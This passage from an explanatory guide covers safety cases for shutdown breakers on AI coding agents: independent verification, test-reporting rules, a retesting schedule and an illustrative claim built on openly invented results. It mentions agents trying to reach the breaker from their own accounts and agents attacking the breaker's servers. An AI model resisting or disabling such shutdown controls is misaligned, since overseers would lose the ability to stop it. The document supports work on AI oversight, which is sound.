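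The second and third rows of the table cover OpenAI's failure on September 20, and a reviewer using the table would have asked for evidence on both. The last row follows Perez's advice to treat failure as normal in systems this complex and to prepare for the stop itself to fail.

A safety case can also give a false sense of rigour, because the people who write it usually want the system to be approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the document as paperwork. One remedy is to pay a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe, and to give both documents to the person who approves the release.

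### What independent verifiers can check

Launch rules require a team independent of the developers to test safety-critical software, though this team can be another division of the same company. Nobody may approve their own work. At least 30 days before a flight that needs a termination system, the company must give the FAA its test results, including every failure and how the company responded.

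The duty to report failures matters because a company could otherwise repeat a series of tests and show only the best one. A breaker that fails 30% of the time has a 17% chance of passing five tests in a row, but an 84% chance of doing so at least once in ten series of five.

A verifier with enough access can:

- confirm that the tested version is the one the company is about to release;
- choose a scenario without warning and trip the breaker on a stand-in;
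- compare the company's stopping times with the cloud provider's records;
- read the full log of tests, including the abandoned ones;
- try to reach the breaker from an agent's account.

A verifier can't show that nobody has overlooked a scenario, that a model will behave with customers as it did under test, or that executives will accept an expensive stop. A certificate also describes the system only as it was on one day. The verifier may not even have a standard to apply, since Perez found binding stopping requirements in only seven of 40 AI governance instruments, and none fully explained when operation may resume.

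Companies have been more willing to promise outside scrutiny than to specify what it would involve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes developers' intentions to explore oversight by third parties or boards. California's order on independent checks of shutdown mechanisms could turn such intentions into firmer commitments, if the checks include triggering a shutdown.

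### When to repeat tests, and what to claim

A workable schedule for the coding-agent company would be:

1. **Every day**, software trips the breaker on stand-ins and measures the time to the last outside message.
2. **Every month**, the company stops one group of live agents, and staff carry out one stop by hand.
3. **Before any change in the expiry table takes effect**, testers repeat the results it affects, and restart the count of successes for full-path tests.
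4. **After every real trip, failed test or relevant incident elsewhere**, someone checks whether the safety case would have predicted it. If not, the agents run with reduced access until the case is repaired.
5. **Every six months**, even if nothing seems to have changed, a person from outside the team reviews the whole case.

The claim that goes to whoever approves the release should be no wider than the evidence. "The breaker is 99.5% reliable" leaves out the conditions, the version and the date. "The agents can be shut down at any time" promises success against events that nobody has tested. With invented results, a claim that the evidence supports might read:

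> From October 1 to November 29, 2026, the current version of the breaker stopped a team of 50 stand-ins in 60 out of 60 daily full-path tests. The slowest stop took 2 minutes 10 seconds, against a limit of 12 minutes. These results support a failure rate below 5% in the conditions tested, at 95% confidence. That figure excludes the chance that the monitor misses a dangerous event, which we report separately, and attacks by an agent that controls the breaker's own servers. This claim expires on May 29, 2027, or at the next change to the model, its tools, the network or the breaker, whichever comes first.

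A failure rate of 5% is ten times the company's target. The person approving the release can ask for more tests, limit what the agents can reach, or accept the higher figure in writing. Whatever they choose, their approval should expire when the claim does.
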